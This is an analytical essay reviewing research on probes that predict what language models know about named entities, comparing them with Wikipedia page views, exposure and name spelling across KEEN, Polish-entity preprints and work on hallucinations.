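In a footnote to one version of the KEEN paper, Gottesman and Geva report that they also tried "thresholded log-popularity". KEEN outperformed it in every setting and for every model. But for Vicuna's biographies, the correlation for popularity rose from 0.37 to 0.65, compared with 0.66 for KEEN. The footnote gives no other figures and does not define the thresholds.

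The tie in Vicuna's biographies is weak evidence in either direction because the test set was small, probably about 40 people judging by the published p-values. With so few people, a measured correlation of 0.66 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

The test on questions was much larger, and the paper's charts allow a rough estimate of how well log page views did there. They include a fitted line for the base-10 logarithm of page views against accuracy, with a slope of 1.58 for Vicuna 13B and 1.21 for Pythia 12B. By Vicuna's line, entities it got entirely right had about 38 times the page views of entities it got entirely wrong. A slope converts into a correlation as follows:

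correlation = slope × (standard deviation of accuracy) / (standard deviation of log page views)

KEEN's reported errors and correlations imply that accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.3 in both models. If the standard deviation of log page views was 1 (a factor of ten), the correlation was roughly 0.5 for Vicuna and 0.4 for Pythia. A wider spread would lower both correlations.

KEEN's advantage on questions therefore probably remains when page views are log-transformed, but shrinks, perhaps to 0.60 against 0.5 for Vicuna and 0.64 against 0.4 for Pythia 12B. The claim that KEEN is twice as good as popularity depends heavily on using raw page views, at least for Vicuna.

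### Beating popularity and adding to it

A probe can outperform a badly scaled measure of popularity even if it measures only popularity. In the example with five entities, a probe whose score was the logarithm of page views would outperform raw page views, 0.83 to 0.38. It would even improve predictions in a linear regression that already included raw page views, because the regression could not derive the logarithm from them.

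Similar correlations can be equally misleading. For Vicuna's biographies, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.65. If the probe score and log popularity had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, a linear regression on both would reach a correlation of 0.67, so the probe would add almost nothing. If their correlation was only 0.5, the regression would reach 0.76, and both signals would be useful because their errors would involve different people.

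Gottesman and Geva's published results show that KEEN predicted accuracy better than page views did, but not how much it would improve a predictor that already used the logarithm of page views. The paper does not report a model that combines KEEN with popularity, the correlation between the two, or a partial correlation, which would measure how closely the KEEN score follows accuracy once popularity has been accounted for.

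The comparison also leaves out exposure, or how often the model saw each entity in training. It could have included exposure for the Pythia models, because their training data, the Pile, is public. KEEN has not been compared with the co-occurrence counts that tracked accuracy more closely than page views did in later work by Gottesman and colleagues.

### Entity types and easy questions

KEEN may also outperform page views because the activation at the final entity token usually encodes the entity's type, which a page-view count doesn't indicate. The relations that apply to a film differ from those that apply to a person, and some relations are much easier to guess than others. A model will therefore have high accuracy on entities of a type with easy questions, even if it has learned little about them.

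A second version of KEEN offers some evidence that the probe uses entity types. Its input is how strongly the activation promotes each token in the model's vocabulary, rather than the raw activation, so each weight corresponds to a token. It predicted accuracy about as well as the first version. The tokens that raised the score most included "Players" and "Senator" for Pythia 12B and "Movie" and "athlet" for Vicuna 13B. Those that lowered it were often fragments, such as "istema" and "ppings".

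Gottesman and Geva interpret the first group as areas the model knows a lot about, and the second as a sign of gaps in its knowledge. They may be right, since Vicuna answered 88% of the questions about *Friday the 13th Part 2* correctly, compared with 45% for the average entity. But 1,044 of the 3,472 entities came with a question about their colour. Many of these were probably films, since Wikidata records whether a film is in colour or black and white. A model can often guess the answer without knowing the film.

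Results from early layers also suggest that a good part of KEEN's accuracy may come from clues in the name itself, such as "F.C." or "Part 2". When Gottesman and Geva trained probes on only the first three layers, the correlation was 0.50 for Pythia 12B and 0.45 for Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.64 for KEEN in both. In DeepMind's study of athletes, a smaller Pythia model had barely begun to look up facts by the third layer. However, early layers could also contain some information about how common a name is.

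The biography results suggest that entity type is not the whole explanation, because the biographies are all about people. Predictions from probes trained on the questions correlated with the share of true claims in these biographies at 0.60 for Pythia 12B and 0.62 for Vicuna 13B, compared with 0.47 and 0.40 for raw page views. Only one person appeared in both the question and biography datasets. However, KEEN and page views may not have been evaluated on the same sample. Gottesman and Geva state that they used all 500 people in the biography dataset, but the published p-values for KEEN fit a sample of only about 40 to 60, while those for page views fit several hundred. Comparing KEEN with log page views separately for films, people and places would be a simple way to determine how much entity type contributes.

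### Predicting one model's knowledge from another model

In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed that vectors from a separate embedding model can predict what a language model knows. Embedding models turn sentences into vectors for uses such as search. The researchers asked language models whether statements such as "Garifuna is a population of Guatemala", drawn from two large databases of facts, were true. They then gave the same statements to an embedding model and trained a linear layer on its vectors to predict which ones the language model would judge correctly.

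For Llama 3.1 8B, the best embedding model reached an AUROC of 0.81 on one database and 0.69 on the other. A probe trained on Llama's own hidden activations reached 0.61 and 0.59.

This comparison somewhat favors the embeddings because it uses the best of seven embedding models on each database. Three of the seven did worse than Llama's own activations on the first database. Scores also varied by up to 0.05 between runs. The probe read the end of a whole statement, so the result does not directly apply to probes that read a name. Still, vectors from another model predicted Llama's answers well above chance, even though they cannot contain what Llama has memorized.

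Sharma and colleagues attribute this to training data that the models share. Every model tends to learn widely documented facts, and an embedding can also reflect the topic and the relation, which affect how hard a statement is to judge. So even a probe that beat log page views by a wide margin might measure how well documented an entity is in general, rather than anything specific to the model under study.

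One could test this by training a probe on Pythia's activations to predict Llama's accuracy. If it did as well as a probe trained on Llama's own activations, the score would mostly reflect features of the entity that any model learns. If it did much worse, the score would reflect something specific to Llama.

### Teaching the model about 20 entities

If a score depends on what a particular model has learned, it should change when that model learns more. Gottesman and Geva tested this on Llama 2 7B. They chose 20 entities from the test set and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on paragraphs from one entity's Wikipedia page at a time. They trained for 100 passes using LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights, here less than 0.5% of the model's total. Then they scored each entity again with the probe they had trained before the fine-tuning.

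On average, accuracy on questions about the 20 entities rose by 0.16 and the KEEN score rose by 0.18. Training a copy of Llama changes neither an entity's page views nor its embedding from another model, so the score was responding to something in the trained model that neither could reflect. The entities' names also stayed the same, which is evidence that the probe doesn't respond only to spelling or entity type.

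The scores of 256 other entities stayed fairly constant, so fine-tuning did not simply push every score upwards.

The test does not separate knowledge from exposure, because the fine-tuning increased both. The training text gave facts about each entity, and Llama was trained on text about that entity a hundred times. A probe that detected only how often a name appeared in training would give a higher score after fine-tuning, and so would a probe that detected stored facts. Of the three causal accounts, the result makes the surface-form account less likely and fits the other two about equally well.

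Different training texts could separate the effect of knowledge from that of exposure. One copy of the model would train on paragraphs that state facts about an entity, and a second on texts, such as attendance lists, that repeat the name equally often without those facts. The probe's score would depend on what the model had learned if it rose only in the first copy, and on exposure if it rose by the same amount in both.

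The 20 entities could provide a weaker version of this test, since they received similar training but probably did not all gain the same accuracy. If the score rose most for the entities whose accuracy rose most, that would suggest it measures knowledge, though longer articles might have increased both accuracy and exposure. Gottesman and Geva report only the averages, which don't show whether the entities with larger accuracy gains also had larger score gains.

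### Facts that survive in the activations

Fine-tuning the model on one entity also lowered its accuracy on questions about the 256 other entities, although their KEEN scores hardly changed. Gottesman and Geva suspected that the facts were still in the activations but the later layers had stopped turning them into answers. The simplest interpretation, however, is that the probe had failed, since its scores no longer matched the model's answers.

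To find out, they used a copy of Llama 2 7B that they had fine-tuned on Adil Shamoo's Wikipedia page. They selected 85 other entities for which accuracy had dropped but scores had not. Average accuracy for this group had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average score had risen from 0.46 to 0.49.

They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one place in a model's computation to another. In the first experiment, they took the activations at the entity's name tokens from layers 20 to 23 of the fine-tuned model and inserted them just before its last layer, so they skipped most of the later layers. In the second, they took the activations at all positions from the same layers and inserted them into the original model, which completed the answer.

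Both experiments restored accuracy to about its original level, with averages of roughly 0.48 and 0.51. For "The Deep", accuracy had fallen from 0.71 to 0, while the score had barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.52. Each kind of patching brought accuracy back to 0.71.

The scoring made recovery look more complete than it was. Gottesman and Geva patched from each of four layers and counted a question as correct if any of the four attempts gave the right answer. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. Neighbouring layers usually give similar answers, so the real effect was probably much smaller, but it may explain why accuracy for some entities was higher after patching than in the original model. Accuracy for "Beck", for example, was 0.44 in the original model and 0.78 after the second kind of patching. The comparison would have been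 fair if the original model had also been given four patched attempts.

Even with this allowance, the model seems to have retained at least some of the facts after fine-tuning. KEEN's stable scores may therefore have accurately reflected what the model had stored, but not what it would answer. They would still mislead a developer who wants to predict errors, because a score of 0.49 would suggest that the model gets about half of its answers right, when it actually gets about a quarter right. Recent models also make many recall errors, so the difference between what a model stores and what it answers may matter beyond fine-tuned copies of Llama.

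The constant scores do not show that KEEN detects the surviving facts. Training on Shamoo's page does not change how often "The Deep" appeared in Llama's earlier training data, so a probe that detected only exposure would also have given a constant score. A more informative test would remove the facts about an entity from the activations while leaving the model's past exposure to the name unchanged. If the score then fell, that would show that it depends on the facts.

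## Familiarity scores across ten levels of popularity in twelve models

An entity's page views are the same whichever language model processes its name, so if familiarity probes measured only popularity, their scores should rise with page views about equally in every model. Two preprints by Grzegorz Brzezinka from July 2026 let us check this, because they use Polish entities, which some of the tested models had probably seen far more often in training than others. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* compared very famous entities with very obscure ones. The second preprint, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, covered ten levels of popularity.

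### Famous, obscure and invented names

The first preprint tested four models from Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with between 1.5 billion and 11 billion parameters. For each of four entity types (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), Brzezinka collected 42 well-known names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones, and asked the models a one-sentence question about each. The main results come from activations at the last token of the question, several tokens after the name. Activations there are less affected by rare strings of letters, which can produce unusual activations at their own tokens regardless of what the model knows.

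A linear probe separated well-known from invented athletes with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all four models. Reporting the best of several dozen layers inflates such scores. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and again picked the best layer, one run in 20 reached 0.72 to 0.74 or more. The actual scores are far above that.

The models' answers improved much more with size than the probe scores did. A strict automatic judge marked the answers fully correct for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 well-known athletes, from the smallest model to the largest. It marked some answers wrong because they were cut off or hard to parse, and a more lenient standard gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smallest model's probe scores separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, although the model rarely described the famous ones without an error. The probe could still be reading out knowledge, because a ranking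 can be perfect even if the model knows very little about the famous athletes, as long as it knows less about the invented ones.

Among only the well-known athletes, the probes were much less reliable at predicting which ones the model would describe correctly. The AUROC was 0.93 in the 11B model, but that model gave wrong answers for only nine athletes. In the 1.5B model, the AUROC was 0.58 on the most evenly divided set.

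Brzezinka's measure of how widely activations spread needs no labels. It squares each number in an MLP activation, divides each square by their total, and measures how unevenly the resulting shares are distributed. For example, an activation of (3, 1) has shares of 0.9 and 0.1, whose squares sum to 0.82, while the evenly spread (2, 2) gives 0.5. Activity tended to spread over more neurons for unfamiliar names.

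Results from this spread measure first suggested that the signal depends on the model. In two Gemma 4 models from Google, the measure separated well-known from invented cities and writers at 0.92 to 1.00, about as well as in Bielik. For athletes and musicians, many of whom are famous mainly in Poland, it reached only 0.66 to 0.87. But comparing famous and invented names cannot show whether the score rises steadily with popularity between the extremes.

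### Ten page-view deciles

For the second preprint, Brzezinka assembled 1,200 real Polish entities of the same four types and sorted them by 12 months of Wikipedia page views into ten equal groups, or deciles. The dataset also included 240 fabricated names that matched the real ones in token length. The 12 models came from four families: Bielik, Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3, and PLLuM, a second Polish family presented in *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025).

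The probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the question. It learned to separate entities in the top deciles from fabricated ones, so its score estimates the chance that an entity is real, not the share of questions about it that the model will answer correctly.

Brzezinka tested the probe's predictions on 240 of the real entities and 80 of the fabricated ones, all held out from the probe's training. Each model gave five answers per entity, and a language model judged them. The table shows one model from each family.

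| Model | Score and page views (Spearman) | Real versus fabricated (AUROC) | Wrong versus right answers (AUROC) | Real entities with mostly right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.567 | 0.934 | 0.764 | about 51 of 240 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.277 | 0.903 | 0.722 | 25 of 240 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.111 | 0.859 | 0.914 | 7 of 240 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.092 | 0.871 | 0.409 | 13 of the 149 it answered |

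(The count for Bielik follows from its error rate of 84.1% on all 320 test entities, if it got none of the fabricated ones right.)

Scores rose clearly with page views in Bielik 11B but hardly at all in Qwen3 14B and Gemma 4 12B. With 1,200 entities, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.03, so the difference between the models is too large to be due to chance. Taking the logarithm of page views would not change these rank correlations.

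### The same page views, different scores

The gap between the models is good evidence that page views don't fully explain the familiarity scores. The entities, their page views and the probe training method were the same for every model, so the difference must come from the models. Some of it could be noise if the probes for Gemma 4 and Qwen3 were worse. But those probes still separated real from fabricated names quite well, with AUROCs only 0.06 to 0.08 below Bielik's, while their correlations with page views were less than a fifth of Bielik's.

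The result also counts against a simple form of the surface-form account, in which popular entities score higher because their names look different. All the models processed the same names, so spelling clues should have produced similar correlations in each model.

Exposure could easily explain the pattern. Models are not given page-view statistics, so an entity's popularity can affect their activations only through the training text. Bielik's training text might mention a popular Polish novelist 3,000 times and an obscure one 30 times, while Qwen3's might mention the popular one three times and the obscure one never. The two novelists would then be easy to rank in Bielik and nearly indistinguishable in Qwen3, even though neither novelist's page views had changed.

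The readout account is also consistent with this result, since Bielik answered more questions correctly as well. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), its developers' report, describes knowledge specific to Polish culture as a particular strength of the model. A model that has learned more facts about popular Polish entities than obscure ones could give the popular ones higher familiarity scores because of those facts.

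Even a probe that measured exposure perfectly would not correlate perfectly with page views. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), page views had a Spearman correlation of only 0.35 with how often entities' names appeared in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), page views explained about 20% of the variation in how well language models recognized names, but celebrities accounted for most of that relationship. The page views in Brzezinka's data are also more recent than the models' training text, and the lowest decile includes pages with no views, which are all tied.

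Bielik's correlation of 0.567 looks high by comparison, and the probe's training probably contributed to it. All the real examples in training were popular, so the regression could use anything in the activations that marks popular entities. A probe trained on real entities from every decile might follow page views less closely. Since all the probes had the same kind of training, this problem affects the interpretation of each correlation by itself more than the comparison between models.

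### Before and after Polish training

Bielik differs from Gemma 4 and Qwen3 in many ways besides the language of its training text. PLLuM allows a closer comparison because its developers further trained existing models on Polish. Brzezinka measured how strongly the familiarity score followed page views in the original models and the PLLuM models made from them.

| Original model | Original model's correlation | PLLuM model's correlation |
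|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.102 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.193 | 0.359 |

The correlation rose by about 0.17 in both cases, although the architecture and number of parameters stayed the same. Size does not seem to be the main influence, since the smaller PLLuM model had the higher correlation. The increase is the strongest evidence in the preprint that the score depends on the text a model was trained on, but it comes from only two comparisons. The developers also trained the PLLuM models to follow instructions, which may have affected the activations.

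The comparison cannot separate exposure from knowledge, because more Polish text gives a model both more mentions of Polish entities and more facts about them. Gottesman and Geva's experiment with 20 entities has the same limitation.

Polish training might also have made the models better at distinguishing natural-looking Polish names from odd ones. If popular people tend to have more typical names, that could raise the correlation even if the models recognize particular people no better than before. The effect would have to be fairly large to explain the whole rise, but the comparison does not rule it out.

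### What a name's spelling gives away

This objection applies more to the separation between real and fabricated entities than to the correlation with page views. The fabricated names matched the real ones only in token length, so an invented surname could combine syllables in a way that is rare in Polish names.

To measure how much such clues reveal, Brzezinka trained classifiers on the text of the names alone. The best one used character n-grams (short runs of letters such as "owsk") and separated real from fabricated names with an AUROC of 0.786. Length and token count reached at most 0.61. The probes scored 0.859 to 0.934, which is 0.07 to 0.15 higher than the best of these classifiers.

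The classifier's score of 0.786 is closer to a lower bound on what the form of a name can explain, though the preprint treats it as an upper bound. The classifier learned what Polish names look like only from the names in the dataset. A language model is trained on vastly more names, so its activations could contain a much better estimate of whether a name looks natural. A probe could exceed 0.786 by using that estimate alone.

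The first preprint gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Its linear probes distinguished obscure real athletes from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.91, which overlaps with the second preprint's range for real and fabricated entities. As with the spread measure, the form of the names could account for much of the probes' success.

Qwen3 and Gemma 4 also fit this interpretation. Their probes separated real from fabricated entities well, but gave popular entities only slightly higher scores than obscure ones. If the scores of real entities mainly reflected mentions in the training text, we would expect a larger gap. Probes that detect whether a name looks real would produce high AUROCs with only a weak link between scores and page views. That link was much stronger in Bielik, which suggests that its probe also detects something else.

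The language of the question made little difference. When Brzezinka replaced the Polish question with an English one in two model families and left the names unchanged, the probes kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC. The signal therefore seems to come mainly from the name. The preprint is inconsistent about whether this also holds for entities that the probe was not trained on. Brzezinka leaves that test to future work in the discussion, but reports in the limitations section that transfer held for Bielik and weakened for Gemma 4.

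### Refusals in Gemma 4

Of the four models in the table, only Gemma 4 12B ever refused to answer. It refused 44% of the time for real entities and 62% of the time for fabricated ones. The type of entity mattered much more than whether it was real. The model refused 52% to 64% of the time for the three kinds of people, but only 3% of the time for cities. The refusals seem to reflect a general caution about biographies as well as a response to unfamiliar names.

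These refusals explain why the probe appeared to do worse than guessing at predicting Gemma 4's errors, with an AUROC of 0.409. The judge often marked refusals as correct. In one check, it had done so for 327 of 543 refusals, though another passage of the preprint gives the share as about 88%. Since most refusals concerned unfamiliar people, low familiarity scores often went with answers marked correct. Excluding refusals left 149 entities, and Gemma 4 was mostly correct about only 13 of them, too few for a useful estimate of the probe's accuracy.

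Brzezinka also changed how often Gemma 4 refused by steering its activations along a familiarity direction, calculated as the average activation for 42 known athletes minus the average for 84 obscure or fabricated ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure or fabricated athletes from 73% to zero, and the model invented biographies for them instead.

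The steering vectors were fairly small, at about 39% of the activation's length in the first case and 13% in the second. In the Gemma 2 experiments by Ferrando and colleagues, the vectors were about twice the activation's length. However, Brzezinka added them at every position instead of only a few. Random directions of the same length never caused a refusal, and they made all the output incoherent at the strengths that produced the strongest effects.

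As in Gemma 2, steering shows that the direction affects refusals, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. Brzezinka acknowledges that the direction may also encode popularity or the form of the names.

### Deciding when to answer

A developer could use a familiarity score as a gate that decides, before the model writes anything, whether to let it answer or to look the entity up. Brzezinka compared gates by AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve. To calculate it, we rank the entities from most to least familiar, measure the model's error rate on the first one, then on the first two, and so on, and average these rates.

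If the answers about four entities, in that order, are right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rates over the first one, two, three and four answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The AURC is the mean of these rates, 0.33, and lower is better. A perfect gate would put both right answers first and score 0.21, while random rankings would average 0.5, the overall error rate.

For Bielik 11B, the probe scored 0.701, compared with 0.841 for a random ranking. The model answered correctly for about 51 of the 320 entities, so a perfect gate would score about 0.55. The probe therefore achieved roughly half of the possible improvement over a random ranking.

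Some of this improvement required only detecting the 80 fabricated names. A gate that put them all last and ranked the real entities at random would have scored about 0.79, achieving a third of the probe's improvement. A list of Wikipedia pages could do the same without access to the model. The rest of the improvement came from ranking the real entities. Page views would also help with that, because Bielik's probe scores rise with them.

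The probe outperformed two other signals available before generation in Bielik and Gemma 4, and tied with one of them, the spread measure, in PLLuM. In Qwen3 the spread measure was slightly better, at 0.916 compared with 0.923. The differences are small and the models mostly answered wrongly, so these results are weak evidence of how the gates would rank on easier questions.

The methods that examined generated answers did better on average, with AURCs of 0.708 to 0.773 compared with 0.797 for the probe. Most of their advantage came from Gemma 4, where the judge had counted many refusals as correct. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, did best among them overall. In Bielik it scored 0.697, almost the same as the probe, but it needed five generated answers for each entity.

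### Whether the score adds to page views

Even Qwen3's AUROC of 0.914, the highest in the table for predicting errors, could arise from page views alone. Suppose the seven entities it answered mostly correctly were all among the 24 test entities in the top decile. Page views would rank them above all 216 wrongly answered entities in lower deciles and, on average, above half of the 17 in the top decile. The AUROC would be (216 + 8.5)/233, or 0.96.

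Brzezinka therefore tested whether the familiarity score helps predict errors after accounting for popularity. One regression predicted errors from the logarithm of page views and the type of entity, and a second also used the familiarity score. Adding the score significantly improved the predictions for Bielik 11B (p = 0.013) and Qwen3 14B (p < 0.001). Brzezinka concludes that popularity is a strong baseline but does not fully explain the link between the score and errors.

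The Qwen3 result is hard to trust despite its smaller p-value. The second regression estimated five effects (one for page views, three for the differences between four entity types, and one for familiarity), but Qwen3 gave mostly right answers for only seven entities. If it got no musicians right, for example, the regression could predict every error about musicians from entity type alone. The p-value also relies on an approximation that works well only with many cases of both outcomes.

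Bielik's result is more reliable because it rests on about 51 mostly correct entities, but the improvement seems small. For a test that adds one variable, p = 0.013 corresponds to a chi-squared value of about 6.2, so the observed outcomes are e^(6.2/2), or about 22, times as probable under the second regression. Over 240 entities, that is an average improvement of 1.3% per entity. This is comparable to a partial correlation of about 0.16 between familiarity and accuracy after controlling for page views and entity type.

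A probe that detected only exposure could produce a result of this size. Suppose exposure has a correlation of 0.8 with the probe score, 0.7 with page views and 0.5 with accuracy, and these three are related to one another only through exposure. The probe score then has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with page views, nearly the same as in Bielik. Its correlation with accuracy is 0.40, and that of page views with accuracy is 0.35. The partial correlation between score and accuracy is

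(0.40 − 0.56 × 0.35) / √((1 − 0.56²)(1 − 0.35²)) = 0.26

This is larger than the estimate for Bielik, although the probe in the example contains no information about knowledge beyond exposure. The probe improves the predictions only because it measures exposure more accurately than page views do. The three correlations are invented, and different values would give a different result, but they are plausible enough that the Bielik finding is not evidence that the probe measures more than exposure.

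The test still supports the narrower claim that, for the Polish entities in this dataset, Bielik's activations probably contain some information about its errors that log page views and entity type do not. Brzezinka could not have obtained this information from the page-view table alone. It might be useful to a developer who cannot count names in a model's training text, even if exposure is its only source.

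## False answers about well-known entities

High page views and high familiarity scores both predict that a model will answer correctly. But Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy even though his name was familiar, and such errors may limit what any familiarity probe can predict. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (October 2025, revised July 2026), Chi Seng Cheang and colleagues separated these errors from guesses about unfamiliar names and measured how well page views and probes detected each kind.

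### Guesses and wrong associations

A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", an answer that has little to do with her and that it might give for many other people. Cheang and colleagues call this an unassociated hallucination. For Barack Obama, a model might answer "Chicago" because the two often appear together in its training text. They call this an associated hallucination, a false answer that comes from a strong learned link with the subject.

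The same link can also produce correct answers, for example about where Obama lived before he became president. (The paper's example is that he studied in Chicago, but he taught there and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.) Cheang and colleagues therefore expected activations to reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. If they are right, a probe could detect the Portland error but not the Chicago one.

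The questions asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, which usually have one checkable answer that is hard to guess from the name. Two models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, completed 12,293 prompts such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Software compared each answer with Wikidata, and another language model judged the answers that did not match.

### Labelling errors by blocking attention

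To find out whether an answer depended on the subject, Cheang and colleagues ran the prompt again with attention to the subject's tokens blocked, so that the name could not influence the answer. They compared the model's output probabilities in the two runs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

P and Q are the probabilities with and without the name, and KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log₂(P/M), weighted by P. The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

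Suppose the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 80% when it can use Obama's name and 10% when it cannot. If we treat all other answers as one, the divergence is 0.40. If the probability of "Portland" falls only from 20% to 10% without Johnston's name, the divergence is 0.01.

The threshold was the average divergence for the model's correct answers. False answers above it counted as associated, and the rest as unassociated.

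| Answers | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's false answers and 14% of Mistral's. The threshold for counting an error as associated was the average subject dependence of correct answers. Many correct answers must fall below that average, so an error can depend on its subject as much as some correct answers do and still count as unassociated. A lower threshold would have produced more associated errors.

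A large divergence also does not prove that the model has learned a wrong association about the person. Given an unknown person with a Swedish name, a model might guess a Swedish name for the father, and blocking the subject would change that guess too. Such guesses probably rarely crossed the threshold, though, because associated errors were very uncommon among obscure people.

### Errors at each level of popularity

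Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 94% were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most popular group, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors.

Associated errors therefore became more common with popularity, roughly in step with correct answers. Excluding unassociated errors, 14 of every 66 answers (21%) about the most popular people were wrong, compared with one in six (17%) for the least popular, although rounding makes the second figure very approximate. When Llama relied on what it had learned about a name, popularity seems to have had little effect on whether the answer was true.

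The total share of false answers fell from 95% in the least popular group to 48% in the most popular. The link between popularity and hallucination in *When Not to Trust Language Models* therefore holds in these data too, although the paper reporting them presents its finding as contradicting that link. Even for the most popular people, unassociated errors outnumbered associated ones by more than two to one. Popularity predicts many errors but is almost no help in predicting those that come from wrong associations.

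### What page views and probes detect

Cheang and colleagues compared three probes with two simpler signals, page views and the probability the model assigned to its answer. The subject probe, following Gottesman and Geva, reads the final entity token in three neighbouring layers. The attention probe uses the attention weights from the end of the prompt to the name, and the last-token probe reads the final layer just before the answer.

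For each kind of error, they trained the probes on 1,000 false and 1,000 correct answers and tested all five detectors on 200 of each. The AUROCs in the table are averages over five random data splits. For two rows, the paper's appendix gives different Mistral figures, shown in brackets.

| Detector | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
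| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 (0.81) | 0.52 (0.57) |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Subject probe | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 (0.89) | 0.57 (0.59) |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Last-token probe | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

The main figures for Mistral's subject probe, 0.81 and 0.57, are the same as the appendix figures for page views. Someone probably copied the page-view results into the wrong row. If so, the subject probe reached 0.89 and 0.59.

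Page views detect unassociated errors about as well as the subject probe does. The probe scores 0.04 higher in Llama. In Mistral, it scores 0.03 lower in the main table but 0.08 higher in the appendix. Cheang and colleagues did not test how much adding the probe to page views would improve detection.

Page views predict associated errors at close to chance, and the subject probe does only slightly better. Since page views predict these errors so poorly, popularity can hardly explain whatever the probe detects.

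The subject probe may be detecting which relation the prompt asks about rather than anything about the person. The prompts put the relation before the name, as in "The birth date of [person] is", so the activation at the final entity token can encode the relation. KEEN avoids this by placing each name after the same neutral phrase. A modest difference in the mix of relations between correct answers and associated errors would be enough to produce Llama's result. If, hypothetically, 60% of correct answers but only 30% of associated errors concerned dates of birth, a detector that used only the relation would have an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.30)/2 = 0.65, the same as Llama's subject probe.

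The subject probe would also have an unfair advantage if the random splits put questions about the same person in both the training and test sets. Gottesman and Geva avoided this problem by splitting their data by entity.

Even Llama's last-token probe, the best detector of associated errors, would be of limited use. At its middle threshold, it caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Of 1,000 answers about the most popular people, we would expect 520 to be correct and 140 to be associated errors. If the same rates applied, the probe would flag about 84 of those errors and 167 of the correct answers, so two out of three of these warnings would be false alarms. The version for unassociated errors caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged under 8% of correct answers.

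Sampling more answers did not help much with associated errors either. Cheang and colleagues generated five answers per question and used the agreement among them to detect errors. In both models, the AUROC was about 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones. A model that strongly links Obama with Chicago will tend to repeat the same mistake across samples.

### How much of the contrast comes from the labels

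Cheang and colleagues used dependence on the subject to define the two kinds of error, so some of the difference between them is built in. Suppose that dependence were unrelated to accuracy in some model, and that the threshold were the median for both correct and false answers. Every unassociated error would then lie below the threshold, while half of the correct answers would lie above it. A random unassociated error would depend less on its subject than a random correct answer in 75% of pairs. Dependence would therefore distinguish unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.75, even though it could not predict errors in general.

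Associated errors would be just as detectable in the opposite direction, because they all lie above the threshold. A probe trained on them could learn to flag unusually strong dependence on the subject and score as high as 0.75 without any information about truth. The labels could therefore also account for part of the weak signals, between 0.57 and 0.69, that the probes found for associated errors.

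The labels also sort errors by confidence. In the earlier example, the Obama answer had a large divergence partly because the model gave "Chicago" a probability of 80%. An answer that starts at 20% cannot fall nearly as far. The associated group will therefore contain mainly confident errors. As one would expect, answer probability detects unassociated errors well but fails on associated ones.

For page views, we can undo the split. When a single score ranks two kinds of error against the same correct answers, its AUROC for all the errors together is the average of the two AUROCs, weighted by how common each kind is. For Llama this gives

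0.84 × 0.87 + 0.16 × 0.48 = 0.81

This figure does not depend on the labels, so page views were a good predictor of Llama's errors on these questions. The same calculation gives 0.87 for the subject probe, which is probably a little too high because it combines two probes that each specialized in one kind of error. The probe's lead over page views is therefore at most about 0.06, and some of that may come from the relation in the prompt.

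A good overall AUROC can also hide a serious weakness, because it depends on the mix of errors. By the same calculation, if half of the errors in some application were associated and the separate AUROCs stayed the same, the overall AUROC would drop to 0.68 for page views and 0.78 for the subject probe.

### Checks that do not rely on blocked attention

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference in attention follows from their labels. As independent checks, they corrupted the activations at the subject's tokens and, separately, at the last token of the prompt. Both changes strongly affected correct answers and associated errors, and affected unassociated errors less.

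The result for the subject's tokens is not fully independent of the attention-blocking result, because the name can influence the answer only through attention. If blocking that attention barely changes an answer, corrupting the name's activations will usually not change it much either.

The norm, or length, of the subject's activations is a better check, because the model computes these activations before it reaches the end of the prompt, so blocking attention there does not alter them. In Llama, the average norm for associated errors was about the same as for correct answers in all layers. For unassociated errors, it was lower in nearly all layers, and about 5% lower in layers 10 to 15. Mistral also had lower norms for unassociated errors, mainly in earlier layers.

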